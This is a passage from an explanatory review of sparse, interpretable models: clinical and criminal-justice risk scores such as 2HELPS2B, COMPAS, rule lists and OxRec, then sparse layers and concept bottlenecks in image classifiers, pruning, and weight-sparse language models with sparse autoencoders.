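where $s$ is the total. Each point multiplies the odds of a seizure by about 2.7. A patient with an earlier seizure and lateralized periodic discharges has 2 points and a risk of 27%.

The data came from 4,772 patients at three US hospitals. The paper reports 5,427 recordings, but the counts in its chart of results add up to 5,742. In cross-validation, the score had an AUC of 0.819 and a calibration error (the typical gap between predicted and actual risk) of 2.7%. A logistic regression with 21 variables and unrounded coefficients did only slightly better, at 0.837 and 2.0%. Using a conventional penalised regression instead of RiskSLIM, under the same limits, gave nearly the same AUC but a much higher calibration error of 8.9%.

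The score is less simple than it looks. Its second row gives one point for any of three patterns, but patients with the first pattern had seizures 44% of the time, compared with 28% for each of the other two. Five of the six items require someone trained to read an EEG, so only specialists can fill in the score, although anyone can add it up.

*Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score* (Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues, 2020) tested the score on 2,111 new patients at five US centres and one in Brussels.

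| Score | Predicted risk | Actual, original patients | Actual, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |

The calibration error was 4.0%, below the 5% limit the researchers had set, although the 95% interval extended to 6.2%. The AUC was 0.804. This is a good result, especially since 22% of the new patients had seizures, compared with about 13% of the original patients. But several of the score's developers took part in the test, and one of the original hospitals supplied some of the new patients.

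The score also worked when the researchers calculated it from only the first hour of recording. They recommend monitoring patients with 0 points for only that hour, those with 1 point for 12 hours, and those with 2 or more for at least 24 hours. They estimate that monitoring would then miss a seizure in 3% to 4% of patients.

### What happened when a hospital adopted it

*Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* (Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes adding the score and the recommended duration to EEG reports at three hospital campuses in Texas. It compares low-scoring patients in the two months before the change with those in the four months after it.

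| Score | Recommended hours | Average hours before | Average hours after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 22.4 | 16.4 |
| 1 | 12 | 27.6 | 22.0 |
| 2 | 24 | 30.8 | 26.0 |

The reported reduction of 22.5% compares only December with February. Averaging over all the low-scoring patients in each period gives 15%, or about 21% after allowing for the larger share of patients with 2 points in the later period. Doctors still monitored patients with 0 points for far longer than the recommended hour. The study had no control group, and the researchers sent the EEG specialists reminders, which may have shortened monitoring on their own.

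None of the 101 low-scoring patients in the later period had a seizure, although about 17 would be expected to have one based on the score's predicted risks. All 18 adults who had seizures scored above 2. The patients may have differed from those in the earlier studies, or knowing about a seizure may have influenced how someone filled in the score. The study is therefore weak evidence that shorter monitoring is safe.

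Even if the score did reduce monitoring, its brevity may not be the reason. The treating doctors received a report with a risk and a recommended duration, and a computer could have produced both numbers from the 21-variable model. Brevity did save the EEG readers from entering 21 facts. To measure the effect of brevity, a hospital would have to use the short model on some wards and the long one on others, with the same kind of recommendation on both.

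### COMPAS and a list of three rules

COMPAS, by contrast, draws on as many as 137 variables. A sample questionnaire includes questions about drugs in the neighbourhood and whether a parent ever went to prison. COMPAS's owner, Northpointe (now Equivant), does not publish the full formula.

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, tested whether a much simpler model could do as well. They used branch and bound to find the best short list of rules for predicting who would face a new charge within two years, based on 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida. A typical list was:

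1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict reoffending.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict reoffending.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict reoffending.
4. Otherwise, predict no reoffending.

Across ten test sets, such lists were right 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time when the researchers counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. The difference is much smaller than the variation between test sets.

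The list is short enough that anyone can find its odd consequences. It predicts that a 21-year-old woman with three prior offences will reoffend, but not a 19-year-old woman with the same record. It also predicts that every 19-year-old man will reoffend, even if he has no record. A defence lawyer with no statistical training could raise both points in court.

The comparison somewhat favoured the rules. The researchers fitted them to records from the same county, whereas courts across the United States use COMPAS. COMPAS also gives scores from 1 to 10, and reducing these to yes or no discards information. The data were also flawed. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) traces artificially high reoffending rates to a processing mistake in the datasets that many researchers use. A model fitted to such data could reproduce the inflated rates, but COMPAS was not fitted to them. Still, these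 problems seem unlikely to hide a large benefit of COMPAS's extra questions.

In the experiment, the program returned nearly the same rules for each of the ten training sets. When the researchers weakened the penalty on length, the lists grew longer and varied more. This is some evidence that shorter models can be more stable, although any two training sets shared eight ninths of their cases.

Matching COMPAS's accuracy does not make the rules fair. Both the rules and COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones, and more often failed to flag white defendants who went on to reoffend. The rules don't mention race, but Black defendants in these data were younger on average and had more prior offences (an average of 4.4, against 2.6 for white defendants). Angelino and colleagues accept that their rules may be unfair and argue only that a model people can see is easier to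 debate.

That debate has to go beyond the formula, since a criminal record partly reflects whom the police arrest and what they charge people with. In *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool*, Lum, Boudin and Price (2020) examined how charges that never led to a conviction affected the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in San Francisco. The PSA is a published score with nine factors that judges use when deciding whether to release someone before trial.

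### What auditors could not settle about race

ProPublica's *Machine Bias* compared the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County with their later records. It claimed that error rates differed by race, which anyone can check from the scores and outcomes. It also claimed that Black defendants got higher scores than white defendants of the same age, sex and criminal history. This second claim is about how COMPAS works, and ProPublica had to infer it by fitting a regression to the scores.

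Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, object that the regression assumed a straight-line effect of age. If the score actually falls steeply through a person's twenties and more slowly later, a straight line will underestimate the scores of the youngest defendants. Because Black defendants in the data were younger, the regression could attribute the shortfall to race even if COMPAS did not use race or anything related to it.

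To estimate how age affects the COMPAS score, they looked for the lowest score at each age. People with these scores mostly had no criminal history, so age should explain nearly all of their score. The lowest score fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.032 a year from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. This contradicts Northpointe's documentation, which describes the effect of age as a straight line. After subtracting the age effect, they tried to predict the rest of the score with and without race. With one method, a random forest, including race reduced the error only from 0.533 to 0.524. They therefore suggest that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

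Their objection to the regression is convincing, but their alternative is less well supported. They lacked the 12 questions on work and education and the 10 on drug use, and they could not predict the rest of the score well from what they had. Some of the missing questions could be related to race. They acknowledge that only the score's designers can check the reconstruction.

The parties disagreed about what the published equation meant. In a later exchange, Jackson and Mendoza treated it as an informal description. In their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, the critics ask whether the real formula transforms age before using it. With the full formula and the defendants' answers, an auditor could determine in an afternoon how COMPAS treats age and which questions affect the score, but would still have to decide whether using those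 questions is fair.

### Errors in one person's form

A New York parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez after seeing his high COMPAS score, despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. According to an article by Rebecca Wexler in the AI Incident Database, he found a mistake in one of the inputs and went back to the board. But he did not know how much weight that input had, so he could not show that correcting it would lower his score.

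Some errors may also make scores too low. Rudin, Wang and Coker found people in the Florida data with long or serious criminal histories and very low COMPAS scores. One man had the lowest possible score despite a history that included cocaine trafficking and aggravated battery. The researchers suspect that someone entered the wrong data, but without the formula they can't rule out that another factor lowered his score.

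A short public score does not prevent such errors. In San Francisco in 2017, a judge released a man facing firearms charges after staff presented his PSA result. ABC7 News reports that one of the nine answers was wrong. The form recorded no past sentence, although he had spent three months in jail. The judge, prosecutor and defence lawyer all saw the result, but none caught the mistake. Five days later someone killed a man at Twin Peaks, and police arrested the released man as a suspect. According to WGBH's *Did a bail reform algorithm contribute to this San Francisco man's murder* (2017), the judge had followed the recommendation that came with the score.

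After the killing, the head of the agency that prepared the assessment told the judges that the agency would not have recommended release if the answer had been correct. Rodríguez needed a statement like this and could not get one. Publishing a formula makes it possible to show what effect an error had, even if the formula has 137 inputs. Using fewer inputs should make errors rarer and easier to spot, but neither case demonstrates this. Rodríguez, a prisoner, found an error in a very long form in time to contest it, but he had an unusually strong reason to look.

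### Readable scores that stayed wrong for years

People can also read a harmful term in a formula for years without removing it. From 2009, many laboratories estimated kidney function with the CKD-EPI equation, which used only age, sex, race and blood creatinine level. It multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, which made their kidneys look healthier and could delay their access to a transplant. Everyone who used the equation could see the multiplier, but the main US kidney societies did not recommend a version without race until 2021.

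A recent audit of a risk formula used in the Netherlands found questionable terms and mistakes. Dutch probation officers used OxRec, a published formula with 13 inputs, to estimate the risk that someone would reoffend, and included the result in their advice to prosecutors and judges. NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026) reports that it was used about 44,000 times a year. The Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) reports in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026) that the software had never calculated the risk correctly since its introduction in 2018.

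The programmers had swapped the formula for prisoners with the one for people who were not in prison. The software also treated people who had spent less than six months in detention as if they had never been detained. And it used 0.512 instead of 0.571 as the coefficient for drug problems.

The inspectorate simulated every possible combination of inputs. It estimates that the correct formula would have put about 21% of cases in a different risk category, usually a higher one. For reoffending of any kind, the software underestimated the risk in 75% of the simulated cases, by 4.9 percentage points on average, and overestimated it in the rest by 6.2 points. Some errors exceeded 15 points. The inspectorate did not study how often the wrong scores changed the advice or a sentence.

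The software was not running the published formula, so reading the formula could not have revealed these mistakes. But a probation officer could have used the formula to calculate one prisoner's risk and compared the result with the one on the screen. The mistakes went unnoticed for about seven years, until inspectors examined the code in 2025. Staff had little encouragement to check. An internal podcast told them that their judgement without OxRec was no better than tossing a coin, and their training did not explain the formula well enough for them to know when to doubt it.

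The questionable terms, by contrast, were identified early. OxRec uses a person's income and a neighbourhood score based on their postcode, and both can disadvantage people with a migration background. As Maastricht University's *Risk of ethnic profiling in recidivism prediction tool OxRec* describes, the law professor Gijs van Dijck identified the risk of ethnic profiling from the research behind the formula. He published his criticism in 2020, and in August of that year the responsible minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the neighbourhood score made the predictions more reliable. The probation service decided there was no discrimination, so it neither measured the effect nor tried to reduce it.

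The readable formula allowed an outsider to find a problem without special access, which the auditors of COMPAS could not do, but it gave him no power to get the terms removed. The inspectorate warned the probation service about its findings in July 2025, and the service stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026. The justice ministry's Directoraat-Generaal Straffen en Beschermen wrote in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), its answers to questions from parliament, that the service could not responsibly have paused OxRec earlier. The government has since told the Tweede Kamer that using income and neighbourhood can be lawful under strict conditions, and that the probation service is investigating whether OxRec discriminates.

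## Image classifiers with few active concepts or weights

Critics of OxRec could object to income and postcode because each of its 13 inputs had a name, but an image classifier's inputs are unnamed pixel values. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and a pixel that shows part of a beak in one photograph can show sky in the next. Limiting the number of pixels would therefore not help a reader, so researchers instead limit how many items contribute to the final decision, counting either patterns that a neural network has learned to detect or named concepts such as "red head".

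### Few learned features per class

Most image classifiers end in a linear layer. The earlier layers turn the photograph into a list of numbers, here called learned features, each of which measures how strongly some visual pattern is present. The final layer computes a score for every class, and the class with the highest score becomes the prediction:

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_j w_{cj}h_j$$

Here $h_j$ is the strength of learned feature $j$, $w_{cj}$ is its weight for class $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant. The formula has the same form as a point score but is far longer. ResNet-50, a widely used network, has 2,048 learned features, so its final layer has about two million weights for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

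Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the earlier layers as they were and refitted only the final one, using a penalty called the elastic net:

$$\min_w\; L(w) + \lambda\left(\tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert w\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert w\rVert_1\right)$$

The L1 part removes terms, and the ridge part tends to keep correlated features together instead of keeping only one. Lowering $\lambda$ step by step gives a series of models from empty to dense. From each series, the researchers took the sparsest model whose accuracy on held-out data was within 5% of the best.

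About 20 learned features per class were enough for an accurate ImageNet classifier. The researchers also measured accuracy with only the heaviest features (ten for images, five for text) and with only the others:

| Task | Final layer | All features | Heaviest only | Others only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Dense | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet | Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Ten kinds of place | Dense | 83.3% | 83.6% | 81.2% |
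| Ten kinds of place | Sparse | 77.4% | 77.4% | 10.0% |
| Positive or negative sentences | Dense | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% |
| Positive or negative sentences | Sparse | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |

Sparsity lowered accuracy by 1 to 6 percentage points on these tasks, but it made a short list of features a nearly complete explanation of a model's decisions. In the dense model for sentences, the five features with the largest weights did little better than chance on their own, and removing them made almost no difference. Listing them as the main reasons for a decision would therefore have explained almost nothing of what the model does.

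Wong and colleagues then tested whether people could simulate the two kinds of layer, running ten trials with each layer for each of 100 ImageNet classes. In each trial, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw computer-generated pictures of the patterns behind five of the features used for a class, along with the features' weights, but not the name of the class. They then chose which of three photographs the model would score highest for that class. They were right in 63.0% of trials with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense one, while guessing would give 33.3%. When the correct photograph showed something from a different class, they still did better with the sparse layer (57.3% against 30.6%), so they were not simply guessing the class and picking the best example of it.

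This is a large effect, but it depends on how the researchers presented the models. Both groups saw five features, which was a reasonable sample of the 39 or so that the sparse layer used per class, but not of the 2,048 that the dense layer used. Each answer also combined the votes of up to five workers, so individuals would probably do worse. The researchers used a network trained to resist deliberate tampering with its inputs because such networks produce clearer pictures of their patterns, and a short list of patterns helps only if people can recognise them.

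Even with 20 features per class, someone who wants to understand every class may have to learn hundreds of features. In *Take 5*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) also limited the total number of features. Their classifiers have only 50 learned features and use five for each class. On four datasets of similar-looking categories, they kept 97% to 100% of the accuracy of a model with 2,048 features.

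### A bias that a sparse layer exposed

Wong and colleagues also used their method to audit two language models that flag toxic comments. Earlier researchers had found that one of them, Toxic-BERT, treated mentions of religion or nationality as signs of toxicity, and had trained the other, Debiased-BERT, to correct this.

The sparse final layer made the bias in Toxic-BERT easy to see. Of the words most associated with the sparse layer's toxicity features, 27% referred to identity groups, compared with 7.5% for the ten heaviest features of the dense layer. The sparse version of Debiased-BERT had the opposite bias, with identity words making up 43% of the words associated with its features for harmless comments. To confirm this, the researchers added "christianity" to the end of comments that the model had correctly flagged, and 74.4% of them then passed as harmless. With the original dense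 layer, 62.2% did, so the sparse version had helped to find a bias in the model that people actually used.

This is better evidence about auditing than most of the experiments with apartment prices or aliens, because the flaw was real and the researchers confirmed it by experiment. But they did not give the dense and sparse versions to separate groups of auditors, so nobody knows how many would have missed the flaw in the dense version.

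### Concepts with names

In a concept bottleneck model, the developers name the features in advance instead of working out later what each learned feature responds to. One layer has a unit for each named concept, such as "black wings", and the final linear layer uses only the scores of those units. A user can read the concepts as reasons for the prediction, and can correct a wrong concept score to see whether the prediction changes.

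Early bottlenecks needed people to label the concepts in every training image. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoided this by having the language model GPT-3 list the typical features of each class. They then trained a unit for each phrase with the help of CLIP, a model that scores how well a phrase matches an image. They fitted the final layer with the elastic net so that each class had 25 to 35 nonzero weights, and compared it with a dense version:

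| Dataset | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 86.40% | 87.50% |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 65.13% | 67.93% |
| CUB200 (bird species) | 74.31% | 74.25% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 43.68% | 48.25% |
| ImageNet | 71.95% | 74.09% |

Sparsity made almost no difference to accuracy on the bird dataset, where the researchers think the dense layer overfitted, but lowered accuracy by 4.6 points on Places365.

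The dense version was much harder to explain. Oikarinen and colleagues chart how it mistook a photograph of a toy poodle for a miniature poodle, with a score of about 25. The chart lists the ten concepts that contributed most and combines the other 4,512 into a single bar, which accounts for nearly the whole score. Without a penalty that removes terms, every concept keeps some weight, so those 4,512 concepts add up to more than 25 even though they contribute an average of only 0.006 each. The researchers report that the top five concepts explain only a few per cent of a decision in the dense model, but often 60% to 70% in the sparse one.

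In a study on Mechanical Turk, workers saw two lists of five concepts for the same prediction and chose the more reasonable one. About 64% preferred the sparse bottleneck to an ordinary dense network, whose features the researchers had named afterwards, but workers showed little preference between the sparse and dense bottlenecks. The lists gave only the concepts' names, and the leading names were often similar in both models. An explanation that lists a few reasons should therefore also state how much of the score they account for, since a reader can't tell from the reasons themselves.

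A readable final layer also lets people correct the model by hand. Oikarinen and colleagues looked for errors where the concepts were right but the weights were wrong, then edited the weights. For example, they raised the weight of "made of rope or string" for a hamper and lowered it for a shopping basket. Five such edits fixed 38 predictions but made 17 correct ones wrong. Because they were looking for edits that helped, the gain might be smaller on new images.

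### When a concept carries more than its name

All of this assumes that a concept's score measures what the concept's name describes. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives a counterexample, in which a model raises its score for "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Researchers call this information leakage.

Decimal scores make leakage easy. Suppose a network scores "black wings" at 0.91 for crows and 0.93 for ravens. Both scores mean yes, but the final layer can use the small difference to tell the birds apart. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrates the problem with artificial data in which the concepts are useless for the task. A bottleneck with decimal scores was still accurate. Rounding the scores to yes or no reduced accuracy to about 50%, as expected with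 useless concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage about the task as

$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

Here $Y$ is the correct class, $C_i$ is the true value of concept $i$, and $\hat C_i$ is the model's representation of it. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Leakage occurs when the model's representation of "black wings" reveals more about the species than the wings' actual colour does.

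With enough concepts, the names need not mean anything at all. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, studied a bottleneck in which each of $k$ concepts is a random weighted sum of a network's $d$ learned features. They asked how closely a linear layer on those concepts can match any linear classifier with weights $w$ on the original features. The expected squared error satisfies

$$E(k)\le \lambda_{\max}\left(1-\tfrac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert_2^2 \;\text{ if } k<d, \qquad E(k)=0 \;\text{ if } k\ge d$$

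where $\lambda_{\max}$ depends on how much the learned features vary. The error reaches zero because $d$ random sums are like $d$ equations in $d$ unknowns, so the final layer can recover every original feature. The label-free ImageNet model computes about 4,500 concepts from 2,048 learned features. With a dense final layer, 4,500 random concepts could match any linear classifier on those features, so good accuracy says nothing about whether the concepts are right.

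Sparsity therefore serves a purpose here that it doesn't serve in a point score, because a decision that uses only five concepts has less room for hidden information. Srivastava and colleagues recommend comparing bottlenecks at the same number of concepts per decision. But this limit only reduces leakage. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) reports that, in tests with random concepts, a stronger sparsity penalty generally lowered the accuracy a model could get from them but could not prevent it from misusing concepts that belong to other classes.

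Restricting the final layer too much can make leakage worse. Suppose a bird belongs to a species only if it has exactly one of two markings. No linear layer can express this rule, so training may build the combination into the concept scores, where a reader can't see it. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) found more leakage in seven of nine kinds of model when the final layer was too simple for the task, and in 14 of 15 when important concepts were missing.

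Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is worth allowing, as long as predictions still improve when people correct the concepts. If a dataset has no label for "scales", for example, a model can hardly recognise reptiles unless its other concepts carry the missing information. Allowing leakage is reasonable for someone who mainly wants accurate predictions, but an auditor who reads the list of concepts would still miss part of the reason for each decision.

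### Whether the active concepts are right

Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, checked concepts directly against human labels. Their main dataset has 11,780 photographs of birds from 200 species, labelled with 312 attributes such as "wing color black". They obtained concept scores from a predictor trained on the human labels and from CLIP, which was not trained on them.

Each model also chooses a different set of concepts for every image. It multiplies each concept's score by a gate between 0 and 1, which it computes from the image. The researchers compared three ways of keeping most gates closed:

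- The L1 method penalises the sum of the gate values.
- The L0 method adds noise to each gate during training, stretches its range slightly beyond 0 and 1, and cuts off the excess, so that a gate can be exactly 0. The penalty is the expected number of open gates.
- The Bernoulli method treats each gate as a coin toss with a learned probability. The penalty grows as that probability moves away from a starting assumption of 1 in 10,000.

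After training, they counted a gate as open if it exceeded a threshold, and refitted the final layer using only the open ones.

To compare the models, they combined three quantities into a measure called Clarity. $S$ is the share of concepts that are inactive in an image, $P$ is the share of active concepts that the human labels confirm, and $A$ is classification accuracy:

$$\text{Clarity} = \frac{3\,S\,P\,A}{PA+SA+SP}$$

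Clarity is the harmonic mean of the three measures, so it stays low if any one of them is low. For a model with 95.6% of its concepts inactive, 76.4% accuracy and 18.2% correct concepts, the ordinary average is 0.63 but Clarity is only 0.38.

These are the bird results with the larger of two versions of CLIP:

| Concept scores | Selection | Accuracy | Active concepts | Correct | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
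| CLIP | L1 | 68.8% | 8 | 17.5% | 0.37 |
| CLIP | L0 | 83.2% | 51 | 15.3% | 0.33 |
| CLIP | Bernoulli | 76.4% | 14 | 18.2% | 0.38 |
| Trained predictor | L1 | 77.3% | 18 | 47.4% | 0.67 |
| Trained predictor | L0 | 80.0% | 49 | 33.9% | 0.56 |
| Trained predictor | Bernoulli | 77.5% | 11 | 53.8% | 0.72 |

The two Bernoulli models have almost the same accuracy and sparsity, but about half of the active concepts are correct in one and fewer than a fifth are correct in the other. About a tenth of the attributes apply to a typical bird, so attributes picked at random would be correct about 10% of the time. The most accurate of the six models has the lowest share of correct concepts. For a photograph of a cactus wren, a model of that type selected 27 concepts, two of which were correct.

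CLIP recognises these attributes poorly, with an AUC of 0.57 compared with 0.86 for the trained predictor. But the final layer only needs scores that differ between species, even if they don't measure the attributes they are named after. The gates are probably another source of leakage, because the model learns them only to improve classification, and the pattern of open gates could itself identify the species.

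Making the models sparser did not solve this. When Panousis and Marcos kept only the four highest-scoring concepts instead of 64, the share that were correct rose from 38% to 80% with the trained predictor, but only from 14% to 22% with CLIP. Accuracy fell to about 22% in both cases.

They also tested the label-free method on the birds and found that 17% of its active concepts were correct. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the method was built for much larger sets of concepts, and because they counted a concept as active if it had a large effect in either direction. For example, if the model used the absence of a rosy breast as a reason, they counted this as a mistake even if the bird had no rosy breast.

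In the human study, 50 people without special training each judged 30 images. They saw the active concepts and how much each one supported or opposed the model's prediction, and rated from −2 to 2 how sure they were that the prediction was right. The average rating, which Panousis and Marcos call trust, was 0.79 for models with the trained predictor and −0.03 for those with CLIP. Across the eight models, trust correlated at 0.97 with Clarity, 0.94 with the share of correct concepts, 0.63 with sparsity and −0.47 with accuracy. The last two correlations could easily be due to chance.

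The correlation with Clarity is less impressive than it looks, because the eight models fall into two distinct groups and almost any measure that separates the groups would give a high correlation. The result also provides little evidence about sparsity. Leaving sparsity out of the formula gave the same correlation, and sparsity barely changes the Clarity score. With 80% accuracy and 15% correct concepts, cutting the number of active concepts from 50 to 9 raises Clarity only from 0.329 to 0.335. Most importantly, the study reports how much people trusted the predictions but not how often they could tell right ones from wrong ones, which an auditor needs to do.

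One way to avoid wrong names is to find out what a network already detects and name it afterwards. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) rewrote CLIP's image features as combinations of a few patterns from a large learned set, and named each pattern with the closest match among 20,000 English words. People found these patterns more consistent than CLIP's original features, but found patterns with poorly matched names less consistent. Rao and colleagues point out that sparsity does not guarantee that a pattern will mean anything to a person.

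### Removing weights to make a network smaller

Engineers also make networks sparse to save memory and computing time, by deleting, or pruning, individual weights. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) examined how pruning affects explanations of medical images. They pruned two kinds of network by up to 95%, using chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions.

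The explanations were heat maps from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the image regions raising the score for a diagnosis. To measure stability, the researchers took the brightest 20% of each map and divided the area highlighted for both the pruned and original networks by the area highlighted for either. Identical maps score 1, and two random maps would score about 0.11. To measure faithfulness, they covered the highlighted regions bit by bit and recorded how far the network's confidence fell.

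| Weights removed | Training afterwards | Stability | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | No | High at first, then collapses | High at first, then collapses |
| Least effect on the loss (SNIP) | Yes | Falls gradually | Holds up |
| Least useful for further training (GraSP) | Yes | Falls at once, then levels off | Holds up |
| Random | No | Collapses early | Collapses early |

A pruned network is a different model and may use different parts of the image. If it does, a faithful heat map should change too, so a fall in stability is not necessarily a fault. But a hospital that had checked the original network's heat maps would still have to check the pruned network's.

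The collapse after removing the smallest weights has a mechanical cause. Grad-CAM builds its map from the network's internal feature maps $F^k$:

$$\text{map} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k F^k\Big)$$

The weight $\alpha_k$ is the average gradient, which measures how much the diagnosis score would change if the values in $F^k$ changed slightly. With 95% of the networks' weights removed, at least 99% of these gradients were close to zero, compared with 28% to 66% in the original networks. The feature maps were still active, but changes in them barely affected the diagnosis, so Grad-CAM had almost nothing to display.

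Khalid and colleagues conclude that pruning methods that use gradients to choose weights preserve explanations better. Their experiment can't establish this because they trained the SNIP and GraSP networks on the medical images after pruning but did not retrain the others. They acknowledge that the differences reflect both the choice of weights and the later training. A firmer finding is that, under all four methods, accuracy generally fell earlier and further for rare conditions than for common ones, which an overall accuracy figure can hide. The explanations showed no such difference between rare and common conditions.

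Milder pruning does less harm and may sometimes help. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) reports that moderate pruning of a smaller network made its heat maps more concentrated and more faithful. *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019) found that pruning ResNet-50 did not reduce the number of units that respond to a concept people can recognise until accuracy began to fall.

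There is little reason to expect pruning to make a network readable, because engineers remove the weights that least affect its performance, whether or not a person could follow what remains. Removing 95% of ResNet-50's roughly 25.6 million weights still leaves about 1.3 million. The network also learned its patterns with all of its weights available, so a single unit may still combine many unrelated inputs after pruning. The sparse layers of Wong and colleagues are readable because a person can go through 20 weights for one class, but the millions of weights that produce those 20 features are as hard to follow as before. Making those weights readable too would probably require limiting the connections during training, so that the network has to learn the task with few of them.

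## Language models trained with few connections

A language model estimates which token, a word or piece of a word, comes next in a text. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models that kept as few as one connection in a thousand. They wanted to find out whether people can follow how a model with so few connections works. They limited the connections in every layer, unlike in the image classifiers with sparse final layers, where only the last step was readable.

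A neuron in a language model multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into an activation, the number it passes on. A weight of zero is equivalent to no connection. In an ordinary model almost every weight is nonzero, and most neurons respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts.

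In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) produced this effect on purpose by training a layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate a layer of 8,192 neurons that were mostly easy to interpret. It took about 150 of the original neurons to account for 80% of what a typical neuron in the smaller layer responded to. One neuron in the smaller layer helped predict body parts after "own", verbs after "they" and expressions of time after "upon".

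### Few active neurons or few connections

A modeller can limit how many neurons are active on any one input (activation sparsity) or how many weights are nonzero (weight sparsity). Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs each, or a million weights in total. If only eight neurons are active at a time, an explanation of one prediction can ignore the other 992. But those eight still have 8,000 input weights, and other texts activate other neurons, so understanding the whole layer still means understanding a million weights. If only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, the layer has just 1,000 connections to understand across all texts.

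The short note *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* argues that limiting weights is a straightforward way to ensure that units interact with only a few others. However, the resulting models take a great deal of compute to train. Limiting activations takes less compute, and researchers have done it for longer.

### How many features should be active

The most common way to get sparse activations is to leave the language model alone and train a second model, a sparse autoencoder, to describe it. The autoencoder rewrites the language model's activations $x$ as a sum of a few learned features:

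$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is the direction of one learned feature, $a_j$ is its strength on this input, and $b$ is a constant. L0 here is the average number of nonzero strengths. Researchers have mostly treated the choice of L0 as a matter of preference, with a higher L0 giving longer but more accurate descriptions.

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show that autoencoders learn the wrong features when L0 is badly chosen. They built artificial data from 50 known concepts, 11 of which were active on average, and trained autoencoders with different L0 values. With an L0 of 11, the autoencoder recovered the concepts exactly. With an L0 of 18, it found many of them but mixed up others. With an L0 of 5, every learned feature contained pieces of other concepts.

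A simple example shows why a low limit has this effect. Suppose that "France" and "wine" often appear together, that each has a strength of 1, that their directions are perpendicular, and that the autoencoder may use only one learned feature at a time. If its France feature is purely France, it misses wine completely in texts about both, for a squared error of 1. Adding a tenth of the wine direction to the France feature reduces that error to 0.80 and raises the error in texts about France alone from 0 to only 0.01. The autoencoder therefore learns a feature that is mostly France with some wine in it, for much the same reason that the one-feature model of exam scores learned confidence. In the artificial data, at an L0 of 5, the mixed-up features had an error of 2.73, while the correct ones had an error of 4.88.

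Nobody knows the right L0 for a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing the L0 at which the learned features overlap least. On Google's Gemma-2-2b, this choice coincided with the best results on tests that look for a known concept using a few learned features. They conclude that most autoencoders in use have too low an L0. Even the right L0 may not be enough. Korznikov and colleagues gave an autoencoder the correct L0 and the correct number of features for a layer whose neurons they knew. Its features still matched the neurons' outputs poorly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match.

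### A model with eight active neurons per layer

That layer came from their Sparse Transformer. Transformers, the standard design for language models, alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and layers of neurons, which process each token separately. The Sparse Transformer has five of each. In each layer of neurons, its built-in activation limit keeps the eight largest of 8,192 activations and sets the rest to zero.

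To score how readable a neuron is, Korznikov and colleagues gave a language model the texts that activated the neuron most strongly and had it write a description. Using only the description, the model then had to sort 20 new texts into ten that activated the neuron and ten that did not. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Average score, 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
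| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
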